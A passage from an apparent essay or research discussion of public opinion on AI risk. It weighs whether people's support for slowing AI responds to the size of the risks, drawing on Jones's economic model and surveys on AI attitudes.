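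In Jones's model, someone with a *g* of 2 or 3 has a good reason to ignore the difference between a tenfold gain in wealth and a hundredfold one. But nobody has an equally good reason to ignore the difference between a catastrophe that kills a million people and one that kills everybody, or between a 1% risk and a 10% risk. If people's choices stayed the same when the death toll or the probability changed, Ann's kind of reasoning would poorly describe the cautious majority.

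Each of these three AI studies changed how much people read about danger or benefit, or how the texts described AI. None changed the size of the risk or benefit, for example by telling one group that the risk was 1% and another that it was 10%, or by offering different groups different numbers of cures.

Comparisons between people give rough evidence on whether choices respond to the size of the risk. In the surveys by Bullock and colleagues and the Annenberg center, people who saw more danger or harm in AI were more likely to want it slowed down or regulated. But the same pattern would appear if people who dislike AI gave gloomy answers to every question about it, however large they thought the benefits and risks were.
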